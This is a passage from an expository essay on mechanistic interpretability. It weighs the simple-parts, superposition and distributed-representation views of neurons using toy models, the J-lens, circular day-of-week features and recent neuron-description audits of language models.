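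Listing what a neuron responds to isn't enough to distinguish these causes. As the survey notes, establishing superposition in the strict sense requires showing that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons.

### From storing features to computing with them

The network that produces the pentagon only stores features. Its narrow middle layer has no nonlinear function and therefore no privileged basis, so it is more like the residual stream than an MLP layer.

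Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to compute absolute values. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network would need two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). They gave the network 100 features and only 40 neurons. When the features were sparse enough, neurons handled several features each, and the network still computed useful approximations. Many neurons gave one feature a large weight and others small weights. Such a neuron would seem to respond to a single feature unless researchers also examined its weaker activations.

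That matters for Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, where the verdict on a neuron often depends on how many weak activations the auditor ignores. The simple-parts view predicts that a neuron's strongest activations will fit one concept, but this network produced the same pattern through superposition. To distinguish the two explanations, auditors would have to show that the weak activations are related to the neuron's main function or that they don't affect the output.

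In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues studied how far this kind of sharing can go. In their test task, a network receives *m* features, each present or absent, and must determine for every pair whether both are present. One neuron can handle one pair by computing ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

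Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a bias that keeps it at zero unless at least two of them are present. To find out whether features A and B are both present, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. If A and B are present, all of these neurons fire. If only A is present, a neuron fires only when its subset contains another active feature, which is rare if few features are active. The average is therefore close to 1 when both are present and close to 0 when only A is, even though no neuron is dedicated to the pair.

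They showed that about *m*^(2/3) neurons are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. For a million features, that would be 10,000 neurons for half a trillion pairs. But the logarithmic factors aren't small. One of the proofs, for inputs that each have their own axis, uses a width proportional to the eighth power of log *m*, which is more than a billion for a million features. These results describe how the number of neurons needed grows with the number of features, but they don't give sizes for an actual model.

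*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives an upper limit on how many functions a layer can compute in superposition. A network's weights have to specify which of the possible functions it computes, and for *m* functions of the kind studied in the paper, this takes on the order of *m* log *m* bits. A layer of *n* neurons has about *n*² weights, so it can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* functions. The limit on storage alone is exponential in *n*, so computing in superposition is far more restricted than storing. Still, for 10,000 neurons, the limit on computation is around ten million functions, leaving out constants, and a thousand functions per neuron would be more than enough to make neurons unreadable.

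Those results concern what weights could do, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) studied what training produces in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They trained a 50-neuron network to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse input features. With the usual squared error, it learned 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each feature activated five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's activations onto another feature's set of neurons, the network's largest output was for the second feature every time.

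So training can find such solutions, but small changes in the setup determine whether it does. The absolute-value network shared its neurons even though it was trained with ordinary squared error. One difference from the newer network is that it had a ReLU at the output, which can filter out interference. An earlier study with a similar network had seemed to show computation in superposition until other researchers traced its success to a connection that bypassed the neurons. Language models train on neither of these losses, and their layers feed into many others, so these results don't show which case they resemble.

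### Interference weights

If superposition is real, researchers still have work to do after they recover the features. To follow a circuit, they multiply the matrices between two sets of features, which gives a "virtual weight" from each earlier feature to each later one. In the pentagon, the virtual weights are the 25 entries of *W*ᵀ*W*. The task needs only the five that connect each feature to itself. The other 20 arise because the network represents five features in only two dimensions.

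Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that don't help the network's performance or that harm it. They trained two copies of a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have worked. Interference may also make networks easier to fool. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs more than tripled as superposition formed.

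The clearest case in a trained language model comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson. Their one-layer transformer can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", predicting the final "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output raises the score of the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

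The model's 2.9 million weights became about 331 million virtual weights when written out in full. Removing the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights helped the model on average, if only slightly. Even without the interference, there would be tens of millions of weights to interpret in a one-layer model. Superposition adds a lot of interference, but it isn't the only reason the model is hard to interpret.

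The "utions" weight also runs from a token to the output through the residual stream, without passing through any neuron. The stream has only 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so some overlap is unavoidable. That is strong evidence of superposition in the stream, but it doesn't show that neurons mix concepts.

### In the stream but not in the neurons?

Linsefors builds on this difference to argue that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much noise. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream receives its own feature plus interference from others. If it responds to only one feature, training can set its threshold above the interference, so the neuron passes on a clean signal. If it responds to ten, no single threshold suits them all, and its output mixes their results. The next layer reads that mixture from a stream that adds more interference, so the error can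 grow from layer to layer. An error of 1% that grows by half at every layer is larger than the signal after 12 layers, and large language models have several times that many.

The mathematics partly supports Linsefors's argument. Hänni and colleagues found that stacking their layers naively could make the error grow exponentially. They fixed this by inserting an error-correcting layer after every computing layer, which doubles the depth and illustrates the overhead Linsefors has in mind. Adler and Shavit, however, designed layers that compute in superposition without any error, so one can stack them indefinitely. Their design assumes that only a small, fixed number of features is active at any one time. Noise therefore doesn't rule out superposition in neurons, and her argument has to be about what training finds.

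There is a little evidence that real models correct errors. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which slightly altering the activations hardly changed the output. They rightly call this evidence weak, because neurons that each had one job and a well-placed threshold would produce the same result.

The best-known toy model fits Linsefors's view surprisingly well. Its compressed middle has no neurons in the strict sense, and each feature has its own ReLU at the output. Hänni and colleagues note that reading out features this way takes one neuron per feature. The pentagon thus demonstrates superposition in a channel that leads to perfectly monosemantic neurons. The network that computes absolute values and the one that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons are better evidence against that view, but both have a single hidden layer, so errors cannot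 accumulate across layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list deeper networks among their open questions.

Linsefors raises an obvious difficulty for her own view, that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. But a fact doesn't need its own neuron if the model can represent it with a combination of neurons that each mean something more general. There are many such combinations, since a thousand neurons contain 166 million different sets of three. Shone and Dunlap found something like this kind of representation. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

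Her claim is also limited to well-trained models at or near full capacity. A model with spare neurons has no need for superposition, so clean neurons in such a model would support the simple-parts view but would not show whether noise is the reason. To test that, researchers could retrain a language model at several sizes, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, down to one small enough to reach full capacity.

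If Linsefors is right, the original view's account of the residual stream still stands, but its main conclusion about neurons does not. Part of the difficulty would then lie in the connections between components rather than in the components themselves. A researcher could describe each neuron correctly and still be misled by the weights from one neuron to another, because those weights pass through the stream and include interference.

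### From toy models to real ones

Toy models show that superposition can happen and identify conditions that favour it, such as sparse features and a nonlinear function that can filter out small errors. They are weaker evidence about how common superposition is, because the researcher builds in much of what is in dispute by choosing the features, making them sparse, and usually making them independent of one another. Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, and Hänni and colleagues considered it an open question whether even a significant fraction of real features are sparse.

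The account also assumes that a feature is a direction and that a vector's length determines only the feature's strength. That assumption fails for Hewitt's steering vector, because changing its length switched a model between tasks. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* criticizes a more technical choice. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues penalizes any positive interference, however small, while real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts. If so, the toy model is probably wrong about the details of how features are packed. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but were much less sure about the geometry.

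Researchers could test a toy model's prediction about interference by training the same language model twice from different random starting points, matching up the neurons that have the same main function, and comparing their weaker responses. Interference weights depend on the starting point, so if the weaker responses are interference, they should mostly differ between the two runs. If they come from extending a pattern to related cases, many of them should appear in both.

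## The view that meaning lies in patterns across many units

The simple-parts view and the superposition view disagree about neurons, but both assume that a network's activity consists of separate features that researchers could in principle list. People who hold the distributed view doubt this and think that neither a neuron nor a direction is the right thing to interpret on its own.

The idea comes from the connectionists, psychologists and computer scientists who modelled the mind with networks of simple units in the 1980s. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguished local representations, in which each entity has its own unit, from distributed ones, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity. Each unit in a distributed representation takes part in the patterns for many entities. The same weights store all the patterns,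 so a particular memory has no single location in the network.

Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for things as different as mental images and sentence structures, with patterns distributed within each module rather than across the whole system.

### Apes, onions and coffee

Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with distributed representations generalizes this way automatically. Suppose six active units represent chimpanzees, and four of the six are also active for every other ape. Training on the new fact raises the weight from each of the six units to a "likes onions" output by 1/6, which takes the output for chimpanzees from 0 to 1. Gorillas share four of those units, so their output rises to 0.67, though the training data contained nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons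 dislike onions, training lowers the weights from the gibbon's six units equally until its output is 0. Four of those weights also affect gorillas, whose output falls to 0.22.

No single weight in this network stores the fact about chimpanzees, but the units can be easy to understand. Hinton and colleagues describe each unit as representing a "microfeature", a small property that many items share.

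Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, went further and argued that units operate below the level of symbols such as words, and that concepts exist only as patterns across many units. In one of his examples, from the late 1980s, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a description of a hot brown liquid touching china. The same subtraction with a can leaves ground coffee, and with a tree it leaves beans. The results are similar enough to count as one concept, but none is the pattern for coffee in general. If language models work this way, a researcher looking for the "coffee" direction will find a family of related directions that depend on the context.

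### Vague units and precise patterns

A pattern across many units can represent something precisely even when each unit responds to a wide range of inputs. Hinton and colleagues illustrated this with a network that has to represent the position of a dot in a square. With 100 units, one could divide the square into a 10 by 10 grid and give each unit one cell. A dot moving straight across then produces 10 different patterns. If each unit instead covers a randomly placed circle with a radius of one fifth of the square's side, a dot moving across the middle passes through about 40 circles, and the pattern changes nearly 70 times as the dot enters and leaves them.

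Each unit is now much less specific, since its circle covers an eighth of the square and a grid cell covers a hundredth. The pattern as a whole is about seven times as precise. In general, with *n* units of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, the precision is proportional to

*n* × *r*^(*k*−1)

so in six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the representation 32 times as precise. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding.

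Coarse coding works poorly when several dots are close together, because many different arrangements then produce the same pattern of active units. The dots should therefore be about as far apart as the circles are wide. Coarse coding is also useful only when nearby positions should have similar effects, because those positions activate nearly the same units.

### How this differs from superposition

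Coarse coding looks a lot like superposition. In both, each unit responds to many things, each thing activates many units, and the scheme works only if few things are present at once. But in superposition, two features overlap only because space is limited, and the overlap causes errors that the network has to filter out. In the ape network, chimpanzees and gorillas overlap because they are alike, and the overlap lets knowledge about one carry over to the other. Hinton and colleagues also used the word "interference", but only for harmful carry-over between unrelated items.

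If superposition is right, separating a network's features and discarding the effects of their overlap should leave a cleaner version of the same computation. But if the distributed view is right, doing so would remove part of what the network has learned.

The two also differ over how the network uses the patterns. In the pentagon example, five features share two dimensions, and each then gets its own output. Hinton and colleagues expected the pattern to act directly on the rest of the network, and saw no point in coarse coding if finely tuned units first had to recover the features.

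Evidence against neurons therefore may not support the distributed view. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand, which the paper attributes to the distributed nature of AlexNet's representations. But a principal component is a single direction, so this result is also compatible with superposition. Evidence for the distributed view would have to show cases in which a single direction isn't enough either.

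### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for such cases in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They count several dimensions as one feature if no rotation or shift of the axes splits them into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split, because knowing one reveals little about the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle don't, because they constrain each other however the axes are rotated. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point with a horizontal coordinate of 0.6 must have a vertical coordinate of 0.8 or −0.8.

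To find candidates, they took the features that sparse autoencoders had learned from GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped those with similar directions. Then they scored the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on how hard they were to split. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In each, the activations lay on a circle in calendar order.

To test whether models use the circles seen in plots, Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B solved 31 and 125. The researchers then edited the activation at the word for the day or month, moving its position on the circle to that of a different day or month and setting everything else to its average. In the early layers, this pushed the model towards the corresponding answer almost as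 strongly as swapping in the whole activation from another prompt. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 and 10 problems, about as many as it would by guessing.

A two-dimensional feature is well suited to addition on a circle. Going forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a full turn, and a rotation changes each coordinate by an amount that depends on the other. The experiment shows that the models read the day from the circle, but not that they rotate anything. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a later study by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama used ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

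Chris Olah thought circles like these did little damage to the superposition view. Writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he conceded that earlier work, including *Toy Models of Superposition*, had run together two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He cared much more about the second, which requires that features add together and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. A circle can meet both requirements. Each point on it gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so the circle is a continuous family of one-dimensional features, and most existing methods would need little change. (Hewitt's steering vector, whose meaning changed with its length, is a bigger problem for this position than any circle.)

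Olah also suggested that it would be more natural to treat the circle as a single feature if the space between the days meant something, as it would if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday.

### Seven points or a ring?

Engels and colleagues found some evidence of this. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found a small shift of the same kind in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved a day about as far as clock times did.

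They then tested whether the model uses the space between days. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day halfway towards the neighbouring day on the circle. This changed the predicted time by about a minute at most. A push of the same size in a direction that did track the time of day, outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

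Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre, rather than landing between the two. The activations from about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text at first looked scattered. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, seven clusters remained.

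So the week in this model looks like seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. That fits the superposition view fairly well, since seven states could be seven ordinary features, but a plain list of those features would leave out the order of the days, which is in the overlaps between them. Days are also discrete, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

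A quantity with many possible values is a better candidate for a real curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, which it represents as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Researchers call such a curve, or its equivalent in more dimensions, a manifold. Each learned feature that makes up this manifold responds to a range of counts, and the ranges overlap, much as the circles do in coarse coding. A list of those features would be accurate, but the simplest description is that together they represent the character count as a position on a curve.

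Nobody knows how common such cases are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multidimensional features, and they couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed others.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Hinton and colleagues also expected distributed networks to reason by applying many rules that each partly fit the situation, rather than selecting one rule to follow. The network would weight each rule by its relevance.

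Ordinary arithmetic in language models seems to depend on neurons acting together. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced it to a small set of neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb. For example, a neuron might fire when a number in the problem falls within a certain range, raising the scores of the answers that fit.

A model could add 47 and 36 without any single neuron computing the answer. Suppose some neurons raise the score of every answer from 80 to 89, and others raise the score of every answer that ends in 3. Among the numbers below 100, 18 wrong answers get one of these boosts, and only 83 gets both. The neurons don't carry out the steps that children learn at school. Someone looking for the part of the model that adds would find only neurons that narrow down the answer.

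Other researchers describe the same ability geometrically. Gupta and colleagues mention findings that models arrange numbers along a helix, a curve that winds around as it climbs. The two accounts are compatible, because if a helix makes one turn every ten numbers, a neuron can detect the last digit from the angle and the rough size from the height.

The arithmetic case is mixed evidence for the distributed view. A combination of neurons produces the answer, as the view predicts, but the researchers worked out how it does so by finding a short, true description of each neuron.

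### Where is a fact?

Factual recall used to look harder to explain. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers but couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers perform it. According to Shone and Dunlap, results like this were one of three reasons the field moved away from neurons.

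Shone and Dunlap revisited the problem by reading each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The lens translates a vector from the middle of the model into words, using an estimate, averaged over many token positions, of how small changes at that layer affect the model's output. The many neurons behind a typical fact mostly stood for related concepts, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

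The result has two limits. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add a lot of noise to the J-lens average, so its readings of some neurons will be wrong. Also, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower will activate many neurons related to Paris, whether or not they help the model recall anything, so the finding is informative to the extent that the neurons that help the model recall the fact are more closely related to it than other active neurons are.

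It also leaves most of the 2023 puzzle unsolved. Suppose a neuron adds "basketball" to the stream when the prompt mentions Michael Jordan. The J-lens can show what the neuron contributes, but the fact that Jordan plays basketball lies in whatever makes the neuron fire on his name. Nanda and colleagues got stuck on that step.

The number of neurons involved also doesn't show that the fact exists only as a pattern. Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 4 points, and 20 neurons each add half a point to it. Switching off any one of them makes no difference a user would notice, and the answer flips only when nine are off. Yet each neuron makes the same small, readable contribution whatever the others do. Describing all 20 separately and adding up their contributions would fully explain the lead.

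### Readable contributions to a spread-out computation

Both sides can cite results like these because the distributed view makes two claims. The first is that each concept involves many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. The second is that you can learn little from a unit read alone. The arithmetic and the facts support the first claim and count against the second. Hinton and colleagues needed only the first, since a unit active for all apes is easy to interpret. Smolensky's coffee example requires more, because a pattern's meaning there depends on its context.

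Cammarata and others who think the individual parts are simple can therefore accept that computations involve many neurons. Their view would lose support if the neurons' effects turned out not to add together, so that a group did something that descriptions of its members didn't predict.

Hinton and colleagues give a small example of how that can happen. A network has to tell words from non-words, where "wig" and "leg" are words and "weg" and "lig" are not. Each unit detects one letter in one position, so every unit is readable. An output that adds up weighted contributions from these units can't do the task, because the two words together contain the same letters in the same positions as the two non-words together. The outputs for the two words therefore always add up to the same total as the outputs for the two non-words, so they can't be high for both words and low for both non-words.

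The network can solve the problem with units that detect pairs of letters, such as "w followed by i". Those units are readable too, so a computation that depends on combinations can still consist of simple parts, as long as some neuron detects each combination that matters. Arora and colleagues found an intermediate case in Llama, using a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Each step had a clear meaning and a definite location, but in a small set of neurons rather than a single neuron. Steering a set changed the answer.

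Researchers could test how much combinations of neurons matter by switching off the neurons behind a fact, first one at a time and then in groups, and measuring how far the right answer's score falls. If a group's effect is close to the sum of its members' effects, researchers lose little by studying neurons individually. A mismatch would be harder to interpret because later neurons sometimes compensate for missing earlier ones. To rule that out, researchers would have to repeat the test with the later neurons held at their original values.

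## Does a neuron have one describable job?

Even if most computations involve many neurons, the simple-parts view is right only if each of those neurons does something a person can describe. In 2023, two research teams looked for such neurons in language models and found very few. In November 2026, two other teams, using different models and different tests, reported that they are common.

### The ratings of 2023

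OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older language model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron had fired and wrote a short explanation. It then used that explanation to guess the neuron's activation at each token of some further text, and the researchers scored how closely the guesses followed the real activations. GPT-2 XL has about 307,000 neurons, so the 1.7% that Cammarata cites as interpretable comes to roughly 5,200.

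A neuron with one describable job can still fail this test, because GPT-4 may miss the pattern in the passages, or describe it well but then guess badly from that description.

The other project, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used a human rater. It studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of mixed text. This is the model whose median neuron scored 0 out of 14, and which has a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. With only 512 neurons for all of written language, each would have to respond to a wide range of text on any theory, so this model was a hard case for the simple-parts view.

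Bricken and colleagues also set out criteria for a good part. Researchers should be able to describe when the part is active, and that description should hold on varied text, including text written to test it. They should also be able to describe the part's effects on later layers, and the two descriptions should agree. This standard is useful for judging the later studies because it covers both inputs and outputs.

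### A meaning that depends on the texts

A neuron can also seem to have a clearer meaning than it does. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and judged each one by the sentences that activated it most. For some neurons, the meaning they found changed with the dataset.

Reading only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. Suppose a neuron reaches an activation of 10 on passages about chess and 9 on passages about wine, and a researcher reads the 20 passages with the highest activations. If the collection has at least 20 chess passages, all 20 will be about chess. If it has only two, the other 18 will be about wine. Either way, the researcher would probably report one clear job, perhaps with a couple of exceptions, and nothing in the 20 passages would reveal the mistake.

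A larger and more varied collection helps, but only with jobs that appear in it. testingthewaters makes this point about Goodfire's results and lists kinds of text on which the descriptions might fail: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, strings of random words, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). These are rare in ordinary text, but they are the cases where people most want to know what a model is doing.

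### Grouping a neuron's uses by circuit

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. They asked whether the network uses a neuron in the same way on two texts, to avoid arguing over whether the texts are "related".

The researchers looked at occasions when a neuron fired and traced the circuit around it, meaning the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later neurons that used the output. From each circuit they worked out what the neuron was doing on that occasion. They then clustered the circuits and called each cluster a mode. A neuron with one mode does one thing, even if the texts it fires on look mixed.

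One of their neurons responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. Suppose it fires in a passage about skiing in Aspen and in another about the Denver city council. Although the texts have little in common, both firings belong to one mode if the same earlier neurons for Colorado places activate it and the same later neurons respond to it. If different earlier neurons activate it in a storm report and different later neurons respond, that firing belongs to a second mode, even if the storm is in Colorado.

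They found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode whose effects far outweigh those of the others. The rest have only a few modes that matter. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

"Majority" is a weaker claim than the 90% in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, and it includes neurons like the Colorado one, whose second job is so rare that it barely affects the average. Averaging is sensible for describing typical behaviour, but it would be a poor way to look for a harmful behaviour that appears once in a million prompts, because the rare job would then be the important one.

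The number of modes also depends on how similar two circuits must be to fall in the same cluster. Other researchers have split neurons in similar ways and reached a less optimistic conclusion. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) used the relevant circuits to divide each neuron that responds to unrelated things into purer features. *DUNE* (2026) presents a newer method and shows results for three neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, which the method divided into 24, 19 and 24 subunits.

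A model with 270 million weights probably has to use each neuron for more things than a model with 35 billion. But a method designed to split neurons will also find more pieces than a method designed to group their uses, and 24 subunits may not be 24 different jobs. In the *DUNE* examples, though, the differences are clear. One neuron responds to web styling and to conversational prose, and another to chemical, biological and software-related passages.

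A neuron can have several modes and still be useful to the network. The later neurons that respond to tornadoes can distinguish the two uses by also taking input from neurons that are active only in storm reports. Tigges and colleagues give two case studies of how the model disambiguates a neuron's different meanings. The superposition view is partly right about neurons like these, because the network can't determine what a neuron means from its activation alone and has to use the activations of other neurons as well.

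### From descriptions to predictions

A description of a neuron needs a test that it could fail. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and describe it in plain language. They then gave the description to a separate judge model and checked what the judge could do with it.

The judge first had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

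How impressive this is depends on those alternatives. A judge told that the *Titanic* neuron from Cammarata's essay "fires on ships" would do almost as well on random text as one told that it "fires on the *Titanic*", because random text rarely mentions ships. The two judges would give different answers on passages about the *Lusitania*.

Random text also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right about 95% of both the passages where the neuron fires and those where it doesn't. Out of a thousand passages, the judge would probably flag the right one, along with about 50 wrong ones.

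A good score doesn't show that a neuron has only one job, either. The third *DUNE* neuron scored 0.93 on a similar description test, although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A description can score well by mentioning both jobs or only the more common one.

The second test asked for more. The judge had to use the description to simulate the neuron token by token, in passages where it was highly active. Tigges and colleagues then measured how much this helped the model. Switching the neuron off raises the loss. Putting the simulated activations in its place brings the loss part of the way back down, and the score is

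(loss with the neuron off − loss with the simulation) / (most that a simulation could restore)

The average score was 73%. The denominator is the most the researchers thought a simulation could restore, which may be less than all the damage. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and they thought a simulation could restore at most 0.008, a score of 73% would mean the simulation had undone about 0.0058, or 58% of the damage.

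I think this is the most informative test, because the description has to cover how strongly the neuron fires and on which token. It also weights mistakes by their consequences, so a wrong guess counts for little on a token where the neuron hardly affects the prediction. OpenAI's 2023 project scored how well the guesses tracked the activations, so comparing the 73% with the 1.7% doesn't show an improvement.

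In the last test, the judge used the description to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would rarely lead to such text. But the result shows only that the description includes what activates the neuron most strongly. A writer who knew about Colorado but not about tornadoes could still exceed the corpus maximum for the Colorado neuron. The image-generating algorithm that misled researchers about the cat-and-car neuron also produced high activations, although in that case people had to guess the description from the picture, whereas here the description came first.

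### Reading what a neuron adds

These tests mainly measure when a neuron fires. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap started instead with the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Because that vector is fixed, they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The context determines whether the neuron changes the residual stream and by how much, but the change is always along the same line.

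The push is hard to interpret. The simplest method, the "logit lens", treats the vector as if it came from the last layer and uses the model's final matrix to turn it into a score for every token. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, because the layers in between change what the vector does.

The J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026, estimates the effect of those layers. Write *h*(*t*) for the residual stream at some layer and token position *t*, and *f*(*t*′) for the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂*f*(*t*′)/∂*h*(*t*) is a table of how much each number in *f*(*t*′) changes when one slightly changes each number in *h*(*t*). The researchers computed it across a thousand prompts and averaged over the prompts and over both positions:

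*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)

For a neuron with output vector *w*, the token scores are then, leaving out a normalization step,

scores = *V* *J* *w*

where *V* is the model's final matrix. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that the neuron makes the model more inclined to produce, now or later in the text. If the activation is negative, the neuron adds −*w*, and the list turns upside down.

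Because the lens averages over prompts, it keeps the effects they share. Suppose a small push along *w* raises the score of "John" by 0.5 in each of two prompts, but raises the score of "password" by 0.6 in one and lowers it by 0.6 in the other. The average effect is 0.5 for "John" and zero for "password".

This explains why the "John" neuron seems polysemantic when its inputs are sorted by subject, even though it makes the same useful contribution to the password-cracking prompt and the Gospel prompt.

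### One concept at a time

Superposition, by contrast, predicts that a neuron mixing Korean text with HTTP requests must raise the scores of Korean words and web headers together, because it has only one output vector. Each time the neuron fires, half of what it adds is irrelevant to the input, and other neurons have to cancel it.

Bricken and colleagues use a small example to show why training might produce a neuron that responds to more than one thing. In the example, the text is always in one of four equally common situations, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens,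 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favors the mixed neuron. This is not superposition, because the model never recovers A and B separately. Bricken and colleagues expected training on token prediction to favor mixed neurons in general.

A neuron of that kind would add two unrelated concepts at once, which Shone and Dunlap saw in about 1% of their samples or fewer. That is strong evidence against mixed outputs being normal, and it comes from a different model and method than Goodfire's. The toy example may differ from the measurement because a large model doesn't have to distinguish between four situations with a single neuron. It has enough neurons to give A and B one each, and many can fire together.

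The finding does not rule out neurons that have two jobs in a different sense, adding one concept when their activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. Such a neuron never adds both concepts at once.

The lens also has some bias towards finding a single concept. It works with single tokens, so "John" counts as one thing whether the text is about password cracking or the Gospels. A neuron that raised the score of "bank" in articles about rivers and about mortgages would also seem to represent one concept. I would accept that the "John" neuron has one job, because the model has to predict the same word in both contexts, but someone who wanted neurons to stand for ideas would not.

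Averaging removes the effects that differ between contexts. If later layers used a neuron's output for one purpose in computer code and another in poetry, the lens would show only what the two uses had in common. The lens is therefore a poor test of the distributed view, which holds that meaning depends on context.

Other limits are more practical. Many concepts have no one-token name. The lens returns a ranked list of words even for a vector that has no particular meaning, so someone has to judge whether the top words are related. The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model. Anthropic has since published a "J++ lens", which sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readings. It finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Repeating the count with the J++ lens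 would show whether the 1% figure depends on the first version's flaws.

### The same meaning in later layers

After a neuron adds its vector to the stream, every later layer can read it. Earlier work had suggested that models change how they represent a concept from one layer to the next. If so, the same vector might mean something different ten layers later than it did two layers later, and there would be no single description of what the neuron adds.

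Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This is compatible with the logit lens's failure in earlier layers, which led researchers to build the J-lens, if most of the change happens near the start and end of the model. *Verbalizable Representations* reports something similar: readable content appears only after an initial band of layers, and in the final layers it is replaced by what the model is about to output. In the layers between, a catalogue of neurons could use one vocabulary throughout, which would make it much easier to trace how neurons affect one another.

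### Why the numbers moved so far

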